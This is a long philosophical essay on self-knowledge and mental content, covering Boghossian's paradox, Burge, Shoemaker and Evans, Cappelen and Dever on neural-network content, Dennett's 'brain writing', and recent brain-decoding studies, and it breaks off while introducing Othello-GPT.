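Phenomenal intentionality would make it easier to understand how a thinker could find a content by attending to his own mind, whereas externalism seems to make it harder. *Brains in a Vat*, a critical essay on Putnam's theory of reference, argues that his theory, together with some of his other assumptions, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. Boghossian derives a similar result from most modern theories of content. He does not believe that we are ignorant of our own thoughts, and calls the argument a paradox.

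Boghossian thinks we could know our own thoughts only by inference, by inner observation, or on the basis of nothing, and he finds a difficulty with each. Someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias knows at once that she has thought it, before the thought could have affected anything she does. So she can't have inferred it from her behaviour, which is how Ryle claimed we learn about our own minds as well as other people's. Boghossian adds that we cannot know all our beliefs by inference. On the view of justification he works with, I am entitled to draw a conclusion from one of my beliefs only if I know that I have that belief. If I had to infer that too, I would first need to know about another belief, and so on without end.

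His case against inner observation is the argument against reading content off a vehicle, applied to a thinker inspecting their own thoughts. He takes it as a principle that merely inspecting a thing never reveals its relations to other things. So if a thought's content depends on such relations, the thinker can't discover that content by looking at the thought.

Coins seem to be a counterexample. A coin is a dime because of its place in an economy, yet we can recognise a dime by looking at it. Boghossian replies that we can recognise it only because visible features, such as the words "ten cents", are correlated with the coin's value. He imagines a currency whose coins all have the same metal, shape, size and design, but are worth five or ten cents depending on which mint they come from. Nobody could tell the value of such a coin by inspecting it, because one would have to know its history.

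Boghossian thinks that thoughts resemble these unmarked coins. He notes that a language of thought would make them more like marked coins, because symbols of a given form would regularly have a given content, as coins with a given inscription have a given value. But he denies that such a mark would explain self-knowledge. Someone who tells a coin's value from its inscription infers it, even if too quickly to notice, and we do not infer what we are thinking from marks on our thoughts.

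Internalism does not remove the difficulty if narrow content depends on causal role. On such a theory, a thought is about water rather than gin because of how it interacts with other mental states and behaviour. These interactions are relations too, and we normally discover what something causes by watching what happens over time. Boghossian concludes that the problem about self-knowledge existed before the Twin Earth thought experiment.

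Boghossian uses Twin Earth to answer the objection that we can know something without ruling out every alternative. I can know by looking that I have a dime in my hand, even if I couldn't tell a dime from every imaginable forgery. I need to rule out forgeries only if there are some about. In the same way, most of us can ignore the possibility that we are thinking Twin Earth thoughts. But suppose someone moves a man back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth without his noticing, and leaves him in each place long enough to acquire the local concepts and lose the others. On Twin Earth, where people use "arthritis" in the wider sense, he thinks "I have arthritis". He now needs to rule out the possibility that he is using the Earth concept, and nothing he can find by introspection would help him do so. Later, back on Earth, he will deny that he has recently used any arthritis-like concept other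 than arthritis itself. Boghossian suggests that the man has not forgotten what he thought, and asks whether he ever knew it.

The man's vehicles have stayed the same while their contents have changed, so any rule for reading contents off vehicles would have stopped working without his knowledge. But this shows only that someone in his unusual situation is badly placed to know his thoughts. The argument about causal roles matters more for ordinary people, since a thought could be about gin and not water without anyone switching planets.

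The principle about mere inspection may also be too strong. Course slides from MIT (2005) object that it relies heavily on cases of outer perception, such as seeing a dime, and suggest speech as a possible exception. When a friend says "It's raining" in a language I know, I seem to hear what she says without first noticing the sounds and working out their meaning. Yet the sounds have that meaning only because of how people use them. If hearing what someone says counts as perception, we can perceive at least one relational property directly. Boghossian could answer that a fast, unconscious inference only makes the perception seem direct. But a similar process might then tell us what we think, and he would need a further reason to rule that out.

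### Knowing without observing

Burge's own 1988 account of self-knowledge does not rely on observation. Suppose I judge that I am thinking that writing requires concentration. I cannot make this judgement without thinking, as part of it, that writing requires concentration. The judgement therefore makes itself true, and I do not have to examine the thought to be right about it.

The account works for the man who moves between planets. When he judges on Twin Earth that he is thinking that he has arthritis, the wider concept occurs in both the thought and his judgement about it, because the judgement contains the thought. After he moves back to Earth, the narrower concept occurs in both. He is right each time, although he could not tell us that anything had changed.

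Boghossian replies that few of the things we know about our minds fit this pattern. I can judge that I believe, want or fear something when I don't, so such judgements do not make themselves true. The judgement that I thought something a moment ago does not make itself true either, yet knowing what one has just thought seems to be a central case of self-knowledge. He also doubts that we could know our thoughts without any evidence. People can pay more or less attention to their own minds, some are better at knowing them than others, and all of them make mistakes, as we would expect if this knowledge depended on evidence.

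Burge and Boghossian disagree partly about what it takes to know a thought. For Burge, I know what I am thinking if I can think it knowingly as my own. Boghossian also requires that I be able to rule out relevant alternatives. Someone who drops this requirement can say that the travelling man knows his thoughts but cannot compare them across time. In *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, Gallegos (2015) notes that many philosophers have found ways to block the switching argument, but says they have neglected Boghossian's larger worry about how to understand the conditions under which such self-knowledge is possible.

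If externalists can preserve self-knowledge, they face the opposite problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes an argument that externalism and self-knowledge together let us learn facts about the outside world from an armchair. I know by reflection that I am thinking that water is wet. If I also know from philosophy that nobody could think this without having had contact with water, I can conclude that there is water without looking for any. Externalists can weaken the second claim, for example by allowing that a chemist who had never come across water could form the concept from a theory of hydrogen and oxygen. Weakening the claim reduces what I can learn from my armchair, but it also makes externalism less specific about which relations fix a content.

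Davidson thought the whole difficulty came from treating a thought as an object before the mind. He considered a comparison with sunburn, in which a man who examines only his skin can see that it is red but not that the sun made it red. A thinker who examines only his mind might likewise seem unable to tell that his thought is about water. Davidson held that the comparison fails because thinkers do not examine their thoughts. If having a thought does not involve having an object before the mind, we need not ask how the mind can tell which object it has there.

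He explained what is special about the first person by considering how people understand one another. A listener has to work out what I mean by my words, and may get it wrong. I cannot be generally wrong about what I mean, because my words get their meaning from how I regularly use them in dealing with the things around me. This explains why a speaker who says "I think it's raining" usually has an authority her listeners lack. It is less help in explaining how a person knows a thought she has not put into words, the kind of case that troubles Boghossian.

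Sydney Shoemaker attacked the perceptual model more directly. He pointed out that we perceive with organs, such as eyes, and that things look or sound some way to us. But we have no organ for perceiving our beliefs, and they do not appear to us in any particular way. He also held that we perceive relational facts about things by perceiving some of their intrinsic properties. Notes for MIT's *Self-Knowledge Seminar* (2015) contrast this feature of perception with the claim that we know the contents of our thoughts by introspection even though relations partly determine those contents.

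Shoemaker's main argument is that a rational person could not be what he calls self-blind. If we learned about our beliefs by a kind of inner sense, someone could have normal intelligence, rationality and concepts but lack that sense, as a person can lack sight. She could know about her beliefs only through her behaviour. Shoemaker argues that, if she were rational, she would realise that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". If someone asked whether she believed that it was raining, she would see that she should say yes if it was. She would behave in every way like someone who knows her own beliefs, and Shoemaker thinks we would have no reason to deny that she knew them.

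A defender of inner sense can reply that a person can behave as if she knows something without knowing it. The argument also applies better to beliefs that respond to a person's reasoning than to those that do not. For example, a manager may sincerely say that she thinks men and women are equally competent, yet keep checking only the women's work. She may have an attitude that she would have to discover from her behaviour, as other people would.

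In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the English philosopher Gareth Evans had described how the self-blind person could answer questions about his own beliefs. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider armies, treaties and governments, just as I would if asked whether there will be one. Later philosophers call beliefs transparent because we answer questions about what we believe by looking at the world.

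Evans's procedure needs no inner object, so it does not require the inner observer who led to Ryle's regress. It also protects me from the mistake that worried Boghossian, because I use the same concept of war in considering the question and in reporting my belief. But I may learn from it what I have just decided instead of what I believed before the question arose. It also does not work for wishes without changes, since I would not find out that I want the rain to stop by checking whether it will.

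### The vehicle out of sight

A woman may be certain that she is thinking about Paris with no idea what form the thought takes in her brain. Its vehicle might be a string of symbols like a sentence, or a pattern of activity spread over millions of nerve cells, and introspection does not reveal which.

Mental images show how little introspection reveals about the form of a mental state's vehicle. In the 1970s, the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn began a long dispute about whether the vehicles of mental images are laid out like pictures or are more like descriptions. Most people can imagine a map of an island and seem to move their attention from one landmark to another, but this experience did not settle the question. Kosslyn and his colleagues therefore timed people and found that they took longer to cover longer imagined distances. Pylyshyn replied that people might take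 longer because they know that longer real distances take longer to cross, whatever form the vehicle has.

Even when someone thinks in inner speech and can report the words, those words need not be the vehicle of her thought. On Fodor's theory, the brain could compute with symbols of another kind, and the English words could come afterwards. She also does not find the meaning of the words by attending to their sound. When she thinks "I'll go down to the bank", she knows that she means the riverbank and not the place where she keeps her money, although the inner sound would be the same.

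So people normally know the contents of their own thoughts without reading them off any vehicle. The woman's reports can help a neuroscientist make a key only because she can give them without knowing anything about her brain.

### A credit score and where it came from

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to artificial neural networks. In their main example, a woman called Lucie asks her bank for a mortgage. A network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is too low, so the bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank offers to show her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections. When she points to one neuron, whose output for her case begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means, the bank replies that it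 means nothing on its own.

Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is looking in the wrong place, like someone who examines the molecules of a banknote or the ridges on a coin to find out why money is valuable. They think a network's content depends on its history and its place in society, just as a coin's value depends on how people use it.

They contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime. It prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying to divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008, and they say this procedure explains why the output means what it does. They acknowledge that this assumes a symbol in the code stands for division. An inspector with only the machine's voltages could not assume this, as with the gate that computes either AND or OR. So explaining what this program's output means may also require facts from outside the program.

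Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's account of names to SmartCredit. According to Kripke, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and a later speaker can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended to refer to it, so Cappelen and Dever propose that its training fixes what its outputs refer to, as the parents' act of naming does for a name. The programmers start with old cases that people have labelled high or low risk, compare the network's outputs with the labels, and adjust its connections to reduce the mismatch. On this proposal, "high risk" in the output means high risk because the programmers trained the network on cases labelled for that property.

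Cappelen and Dever say that the details are difficult. A programmer might wrongly label three reliable borrowers as high risk. The network could then represent being high risk, or it could represent being either high risk or one of those three people. If the programmer's intention determines the content, the network represents being high risk and the three labels are mistakes. If the content is instead the property that the labelled cases share, the network may represent being either high risk or one of the three. Deciding whether a frog's cell misrepresents a pellet raises a similar problem.

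The way the programmers measure errors could matter too, because training with log-loss does more to discourage confident mistakes than training with the Brier score. Suppose the network gives a probability *p* that a person is high risk, and she is labelled high risk. The Brier score is the squared error, (1 − *p*)², and the log-loss is −log *p*. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the Brier score rises by less than 2 per cent, from about 0.980 to 0.998, while the log-loss, with logarithms to base 10, rises by half, from 2 to 3.

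Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often classifies bitcoin speculators as high risk when they aren't. One version of their theory might then imply that its output means "high risk", and another that it means "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk". They choose between such versions by asking which would give the people who interpret the network more knowledge. The answer can depend on how many bitcoin speculators there are, and on whether the bank already refuses to lend to them. It seems to follow that a bank could change what its network represents by changing its lending policy, without altering the network. Egan would welcome this result, since she lets the interpreter's purposes help determine content, but it is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain how the network behaves.

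In another example, Cappelen and Dever imagine that engineers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks and email the program to a computer in Austin. They say that whether the copy's outputs are also about ducks depends on whether copying preserves reference. If a third computer came to have the same program by accident, it would be the network's counterpart to Swampman. An inspector who had only the three programs could not tell which one arose by accident.

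A more sceptical response is to drop talk of content. We could treat the output of a device that detects stop signs as evidence that there is a stop sign, without supposing that the output means anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that the device may be responding to some complicated property of images that merely correlated with stop signs during training. Small changes to an image, which people may not notice, can make such devices fail badly. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we have not been given good reason to rely on the device in new cases, and suspect that a full theory of reliability would be close to a theory of content.

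Their reply underestimates ordinary testing. Engineers can test the device on thousands of photographs it was not trained on and measure how often it is right in the conditions they care about. Failure on doctored images narrows the conditions in which the device is reliable, just as a fuel gauge may be reliable on level ground but not on a steep hill. Knowing that an output means "stop sign" would not tell us whether to believe it. Content is still useful for defining errors, but the engineers could also define them by specifying what they want the device to do.

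Cappelen and Dever's central claim, that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure of the system", is stronger than their externalism supports. Elsewhere they allow that internal states may help fix content, and even if history alone fixed it, people could still use internal states as signs of content. For example, someone who knew how programmers had trained SmartCredit might find that a certain internal pattern regularly occurred with late credit-card payments, and then recognise it in new cases. Whether networks contain such patterns, and whether they use them, are empirical questions.

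The theory also gives Lucie little help with her 13,483. It concerns what SmartCredit's outputs mean, and Cappelen and Dever accept that it reveals nothing about the reasoning behind them. They point out that people have always explained their decisions without understanding their own neural networks, and suggest that looking inside an artificial one may be irrelevant to explaining what it decides. But people's explanations are not always correct. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for reasons, none of them mentioned its position. The psychologists discovered the effect by comparing choices, without examining anyone's brain. Lucie's bank could do something similar by varying one of her details at a time and checking whether her score changed.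 That would show which details affected the score, but not what the number in the middle represents.

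## Sentences in the brain, from Dennett's cerebral code to the decoding of scans

People can be wrong about their own reasons, as the shoppers with the stockings were, and they can hide what they believe, so it is tempting to look in the brain instead. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, asked whether scientists might one day learn the code in which a brain stores its owner's beliefs and read them like books in a library. He admitted the idea tempted him but suspected it was incoherent. Researchers have since built decoders that turn recordings of brain activity into English sentences, so some of his doubts can now be tested.

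### The critic and his son's paintings

Dennett's example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Perhaps Sam knows that they are poor and wants to help his son, or perhaps his love for his son makes him think they are good. He would deny the first explanation for the rest of his life, so nothing he says or does will settle the matter. Most of us still feel that he has one belief and not the other. A scientist might therefore note which brain states go with the beliefs Sam expresses openly, then use these pairs as a Rosetta Stone to translate the beliefs he keeps to himself.

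Dennett sets out what a brain would have to be like for this to work. The scientist must be able to translate sentences she has not seen before, so the code needs a finite vocabulary and a grammar. Different sentences must differ physically in ways an instrument can detect. The translations must be largely consistent with each other and with what Sam says and does. The brain must also contain a mechanism that reads the writing and lets it influence his actions.

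He illustrates the need for a grammar with a row of nine light bulbs. They can form 512 patterns of lit and unlit bulbs, enough to signal every number from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who learns the rule can read a pattern she has never seen. But if the patterns were paired with numbers at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, and she could learn 500 of the pairs without knowing how to match the other twelve. If Sam's brain used a code like that, his open beliefs would not help anyone translate his hidden ones.

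A finding about locusts illustrates the need for a reader. Researchers discovered nerve signals that accurately encode the position of the insect's wings during each beat. When they replaced these signals with random ones, the locust flew as well as before, so it apparently made no use of the code the researchers could read.

### The brother in Cleveland

A scientist who could read brain writing should also be able to write it. Dennett imagines one who can rewire a brain as delicately as she likes, and who tries to give Tom, an only child, the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, and Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name.

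Tom might now catch himself, wonder what he was saying, and take it back, in which case he has produced a sentence he does not believe. Or he might say he doesn't know the name and, when pressed, deny knowing anything about this brother and insist that he is an only child who has an older brother. We could not make sense of this as a belief either, because Tom does not seem to grasp that the two claims conflict. Dennett concludes that the scientist has not given Tom the belief in either case. To do so, she would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many.

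Tom does not believe that he has a brother, because the inscription makes him say one sentence and changes nothing else. He could hold the belief without knowing the brother's name. A man who learns from a solicitor's letter that his late father had another son in Cleveland may know nothing else about him and still believe that he has a brother. The letter changes what he says and expects on other subjects. He stops calling himself an only child, asks who the mother was, and may look up flights to Ohio.

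This is an argument for belief holism, the view that a person can have a given belief only if he also has many related ones. Dennett does not require these beliefs to be fully consistent, since everyone is inconsistent to some degree. Delusions are the hard cases. A patient with Capgras syndrome, for example, insists that an impostor has replaced his wife, but he may never report her missing. Some philosophers take this as evidence that he does not believe it, while others think that beliefs can be more isolated than Dennett supposed. Dennett also reports a suggestion by Joan Straumanis that Tom might unconsciously invent a name and a childhood for his brother, as an oyster coats a piece of grit. Tom would then have the belief, but mostly because his own brain had supplied the related ones.

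### More beliefs than a brain could store

Another difficulty with a library of beliefs is that a brain has no room to store each belief as a separate sentence. I believe that salt is sodium chloride, but also that it is not green, that it is good on eggs, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. I could list many more beliefs about salt, and then others about tweed.

Dennett concludes that a brain must hold at least some information in the way it is organised, without writing it down. It could store a core of perhaps a hundred thousand sentences and derive the others when needed, but the mechanism that derives them would also need information, such as which stored sentences are relevant to a question and what follows from what. If the brain stored this information as further sentences, it would need another mechanism to consult those, and so on. A scientist who translated every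 inscription in Sam's brain would therefore still have missed part of what Sam knew.

Not every inscription would express a belief, either. Dennett remembered a line in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* about Balzac's marriage in Berditchev. He could have produced it for money, but he did not count it among his beliefs. He also imagines an official who wants to know whether a man is a patriot and learns from a scientist that the pledge of allegiance is in the man's brain. This would not answer the official's question, because most people who grew up reciting the pledge have it in their brains, whatever they think of their country.

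Dennett thought the hypothesis more promising for what he called judgements, the thoughts that occur to us one at a time at particular moments, often in words. A finite mechanism with a grammar could form any of an unlimited number of sentences as needed, without storing them all. But a sincere judgement can misrepresent what a person believes, as when someone tells himself that a man is innocent while believing him guilty.

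### Fodor's inner sentences

Fodor's theory that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner code appeared in the same year as Dennett's essay, and Dennett went through Fodor's arguments in a later review. One is that a person deciding what to do has to represent her options and their likely consequences, and there is no limit to how complicated these can be, so she needs a system that can generate any number of representations. Another concerns learning. People find it easier to take the spades out of a pack of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades, although the result is the same. Fodor inferred that the form in which someone frames a hypothesis affects how well she does.

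Dennett thought these arguments had some force for people but proved too much if they applied to animals generally, as Fodor intended. Some insects learn to tell one kind of thing from another, and it is hard to believe they do it by forming hypotheses. A fish keeps to a suitable depth, but a diving bell also reaches its level, through a series of diminishing corrections, without computing anything.

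Fodor could agree with Dennett that Tom does not believe he has a brother in Cleveland. On Fodor's theory, a sentence in the head is a belief only if it combines with other sentences in reasoning and with desires in producing action. But he denied that the sentence's content depends on those connections. He held that the symbols in the code get their content from causal links with things in the world, which Tom's symbols for brothers and for Cleveland already have. On this view, the inscription could mean that Tom has a brother in Cleveland without his believing it, as a slip of paper in his pocket could. Dennett's story shows that an inscription needs connections to other sentences and desires to be a belief, but it takes a further argument to show that it needs them to mean anything.

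In Dennett's best-known example against Fodor, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and helped to predict the rival program's moves, but that program contained no instruction or sentence about getting the queen out early. The tendency emerged from many other rules. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires sentences only for the thoughts that take part in reasoning, such as the program's representations of the board and of possible moves, and not for every such tendency. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but if some of what we call Sam's beliefs are tendencies of this kind, nobody could find them by translating his inner sentences.

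A dictionary for one brain might also fail to work for another. In the introduction to *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett points out that a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten o'clock, though no shared physical feature makes this so. He thinks the same is true of two people who believe that snow is white. He also sees no more reason to think that their brains run the same program than that they have the same chemistry, given how much people differ in nature and upbringing. In his view, the two people are alike in that we can predict both of them by attributing the belief to them. He admits that this sounds circular, and it has substance only if there are rules for when to attribute a belief. If he is right, a scientist might need a new dictionary for every brain, and would have to establish each one from the person's behaviour.

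### Wittgenstein's seeds

Wittgenstein had raised a more radical doubt in remarks published after his death as sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*, which Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* dates to the late autumn of 1947. No supposition seemed to him more natural than that no process in the brain is correlated with thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts from brain processes. He accepted that when he talked or wrote, impulses went out from his brain that corresponded to his words. But he asked why this order should continue further in towards the centre, and why it should not arise "out of chaos".

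Wittgenstein compares thoughts with imaginary plants. Each seed always produces a plant of the same kind as its parent, but nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant that will grow from it. One could predict the plant only from the seed's history. In section 610 of Zettel he applies this to memory. He sees a man he met years ago, remembers his name, and asks why anything in his nervous system must have preserved it. If this upsets our concept of causality, he says, it is high time that concept was upset.

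*The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973) notes that the passage starts a few sections earlier, with a warning against the idea that we think in our heads. Wittgenstein rejects both the view that thinking is a physiological process and the view that it is the work of a ghostly mental thing. He is questioning an assumption about what there must be, not reporting on brains.

Real seeds do contain something that corresponds to the plant, as biologists discovered when they worked out how DNA carries hereditary information. This makes his supposition seem less natural than he found it, though it doesn't refute him, since his seeds were imaginary. Taken literally, the supposition also requires a past event to affect the present without leaving any trace in between, and few scientists would give up so much of their picture of causation for a mere possibility. In a milder version,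 which doesn't require this, brain processes might cause our thoughts without any orderly relation between the two, as with the light bulbs whose patterns somebody assigned at random. Researchers can investigate whether that is so.

### Stories decoded from scans

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and a speaker may say more than twenty words in that time, so researchers cannot read the words from the scans one by one.

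The team instead predicted brain responses from text. Three people each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories, and the researchers used the recordings to build a separate predictive model for each person. To decode a new recording, they had a language model (an early version of GPT) propose several continuations of the text so far. Their program predicted the brain response to each, kept the continuations whose predicted responses were closest to the recording, and repeated the process.

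When one participant heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder's version was that she had not even started to learn to drive. This catches the gist, but it is a different claim, since many people without a licence have had lessons. The team measured success by comparing the decoder's text with text that the language model had produced without any brain data. On a measure of similar meaning, the decoded text did better than chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points in a story. It did much less well word for word, with an error rate of 92 to 94 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for the text produced without brain data.

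The team also tested decoders trained on other people's scans, and these did barely better than chance. Even a decoder trained on the participant's own scans worked poorly if he resisted, for instance by silently naming animals or telling himself a different story while the recording played. In 2025, however, Tang and Alexander Huth reported that they could adapt an existing decoder to a new person with a little over an hour of scans. The new person did not need to hear stories during those scans, because the researchers could align the two people's brain responses by showing both the same silent films.

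### Descriptions of films and words in the head

More recent work comes closer to decoding private thought than studies of people listening to stories did. In *Mind captioning*, Tomoyasu Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched more than 2,000 short silent videos that other people had captioned. He trained decoders to predict, from a participant's scan, the numbers that a language model would assign to the video's captions. A second language model then built a description from nothing, changing its words until its numbers came close to those decoded from the scan.

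The resulting descriptions identified the right video among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. When participants recalled a video rather than watching it, accuracy approached 40 per cent for the best of them. The method still worked when Horikawa left out data from the brain's language areas, which suggests that it did not depend on participants describing the videos to themselves. Shuffling the words of a description made it match less well, so the scans apparently carried some information about who did what to whom, as well as which things were present.

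Inner speech gives a decoder more information, at least when electrodes are implanted in the brain. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, including that of the mouth and tongue. Their participants had little or no intelligible speech because of paralysis. When participants imagined saying sentences the team had given them, the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with one of 125,000. It could also pick out number words while participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to count in words. When the team asked participants to think freely about a topic, the output was mostly gibberish.

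*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that decodes words in people without implants, using electrical and magnetic signals recorded outside the head. The data came from 723 participants who read or heard five million words in three languages. The system can identify words that were not in its training set, and it does better with more data. Reading was easier to decode than listening, and magnetic recordings were easier than electrical ones.

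### Whose sentence is it?

In all these studies, the researchers relied on information from outside the brain to interpret the recordings. They knew which story was playing, which video was on the screen or which sentence a participant had agreed to imagine, and matched the recordings with it. Horikawa could decode remembered videos only because the participants had watched videos during training and then remembered the ones he asked for. Nobody has started with unlabelled recordings from a brain and worked out what they were about.

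A language model supplies much of what makes the output look like a thought written down. In Tang and colleagues' work, the model proposed every word, and the brain data only helped to choose among its proposals. Kunz and colleagues decoded speech sounds first and used a language model to turn them into likely words. *Brain-CLIPLM*, published in 2026, argues that electrical recordings from the scalp are too noisy to specify a whole sentence, so its system first recovers a few words that carry the main content and then has a language model rebuild the sentence around them. If the system recovers "dog", "bit" and "postman", the model will very probably write that the dog bit the postman, even if the person read that the postman bit the dog.

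A fluent sentence is therefore poor evidence of successful decoding. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that several systems for turning scalp recordings into text scored about as well when they received random noise instead of a recording. During scoring, the developers had let the systems see the correct previous words at each step, which makes the next word much easier to guess. Tang and colleagues guarded against this mistake by making a comparison with text generated without brain data. Their comparison also shows that the brain data contributed little, if one counts exact words.

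### Information the brain does not use

Even a decoder that passes such tests may work like the scientist with the locust, by reading a signal that the brain does not use. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They quote reviews and experiments from many leading laboratories to show that researchers do hold this view.

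The dictum has a sensible rationale. Most decoders of this kind are linear classifiers, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A nerve cell can do something similar with the signals it receives. So if a linear classifier can extract information from a region in a single step, a cell receiving signals from that region presumably could too. Researchers distrust more powerful classifiers because these might extract information that no cell could.

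Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whatever its source. The visual system provides a test because physiologists already know a lot about it. Most cells in a region called MT respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet decoders do better in the primary visual cortex, where one team reached 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent in MT. The likely explanation is a slight bias in how the early visual areas respond to different directions, which has little to do with how cells encode motion.

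A decoder may also fail where there is a representation and succeed best somewhere else. In macaques, single-cell recordings show that regions towards the front of the brain's face-recognition system strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers who scanned the same system could not decode the face's identity in those regions.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* adds that a decoder can succeed using a scheme quite different from the brain's. In the paper's simulation, a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This works because the two notations correspond systematically, although a machine that calculates in binary contains no decimal digits. Similarly, a decoder built on a language model's numbers may succeed even if the brain uses nothing like them.

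One way to defend decoding is to link it to behaviour. In an experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. Researchers could decode the category of shape from early visual areas and from a later region, the lateral occipital cortex. But the information was present when people answered correctly and missing when they answered incorrectly only in the later region. This is some evidence that the brain used the information there. Ritchie and colleagues do not think it is enough, because information in one region may correlate with the answer while the brain relies on a reworked version of it elsewhere.

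They prefer evidence that links the arrangement of brain patterns to a psychological theory of how people decide. Such theories imply, for instance, that we classify clear cases faster than borderline ones. In two studies, people sorted an object faster the further its brain pattern lay from the classifier's dividing line between two categories. The classifier was given no reaction times, so this match is harder to explain as an accident of the recording.

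Another reply is that the critics ask decoding to establish more than many researchers claim. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that a state merely carries, information in a form that the system could use, and information that the system does use. They treat linear decoding as a typical way of studying the second kind. A researcher who reports that a region represents motion may mean only that another region could easily extract information about motion from it. This avoids some disputes about words, but the examples from the visual cortex remain a problem for this reply. If the decodable difference arises from how a scanner averages over thousands of cells, it may not be available to any cell.

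Designers of devices for paralysed people can ignore most of this, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. A cursor that moves where its user wants works even if the signal that moves it is a by-product. But someone who claims to have read a thought needs the stronger result, and the surest way to get it is to change the neural activity and see what else changes. Researchers did this with the locust, but they can seldom do it very precisely in a human brain.

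### What is left of the doubts

The decoders count against part of what Wittgenstein supposed. He allowed for order in the impulses that leave the brain when someone speaks, and the inner speech results come from the motor cortex, near where those impulses leave. Horikawa's results with remembered videos are harder to reconcile with his view, since participants said nothing and the method worked without the language areas. At least when someone remembers a short film, something orderly in the brain goes along with what they have in mind. Wittgenstein described a possibility, which no experiment on actual brains can rule out, but most people who wonder whether a scientist could read their thoughts are asking about actual brains. The gibberish from free thinking gives him little support, because a failure to decode something is weak evidence that it is not there.

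Dennett's question about whether the brain's code is learnable now has a partial answer. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024) used electrodes to record activity in a language area of three people while they listened to a podcast. The researchers left out a word and could predict the brain's pattern for it by using the way a language model relates that word to others. This would not have worked if the patterns had been assigned at random, like those of Dennett's light bulbs. But the researchers generalised from a map of similarities between words, on which "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "Thursday". Sentences with a grammar would need more structure than that, and Horikawa's test with shuffled words is only indirect evidence of such structure.

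The evidence on differences between people is mixed. The first transfer between participants went badly, as Dennett might have expected. The later success with silent films suggests that people's patterns are similar enough for researchers to map one person's onto another's, given about an hour of shared experience. This doesn't show that two brains run the same program, since different codes, such as binary and decimal, can also be mapped onto each other.

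None of the experiments tests what Dennett said about belief. The decoders recover what someone is hearing, watching, remembering or silently saying at the time, which is much closer to Dennett's passing judgements than to a store of beliefs. A decoder may produce much the same text for a participant who thinks the storyteller is lying as for one who believes the story. Nobody has tried to write a belief into a person's brain, as in Dennett's example of giving Tom the belief that he has a brother.

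Sam would therefore remain a puzzle. Dennett imagined a scientist detecting Sam's last thought, that at least he had fathered a great artist, and pointed out that Sam might be deceiving himself. A better experiment would be to record how Sam's brain responds to good and bad paintings by strangers, and then show him his son's. If his brain responded to his son's paintings as it did to the bad ones, while Sam went on sincerely judging them to be great, we would have learned something about him that we had not learned from what he said. We would also have reason to doubt the intuition Dennett starts from, that Sam must have one of the two beliefs and not the other.

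## A network trained on Othello moves, and the search for its board

Researchers can record and alter every internal state of an artificial neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. They can also choose what to train it on, and if they train it on a game, they know which facts about the game its states might represent. A small network trained on the board game Othello has therefore become a standard case for asking whether a system that receives only symbols can represent what the symbols are about.

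### A list of moves without a board

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns a square.

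In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue such lists with a legal move. Its input is written in 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data included no rules or pictures of the board, and nothing in the symbols indicates that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of championship games.

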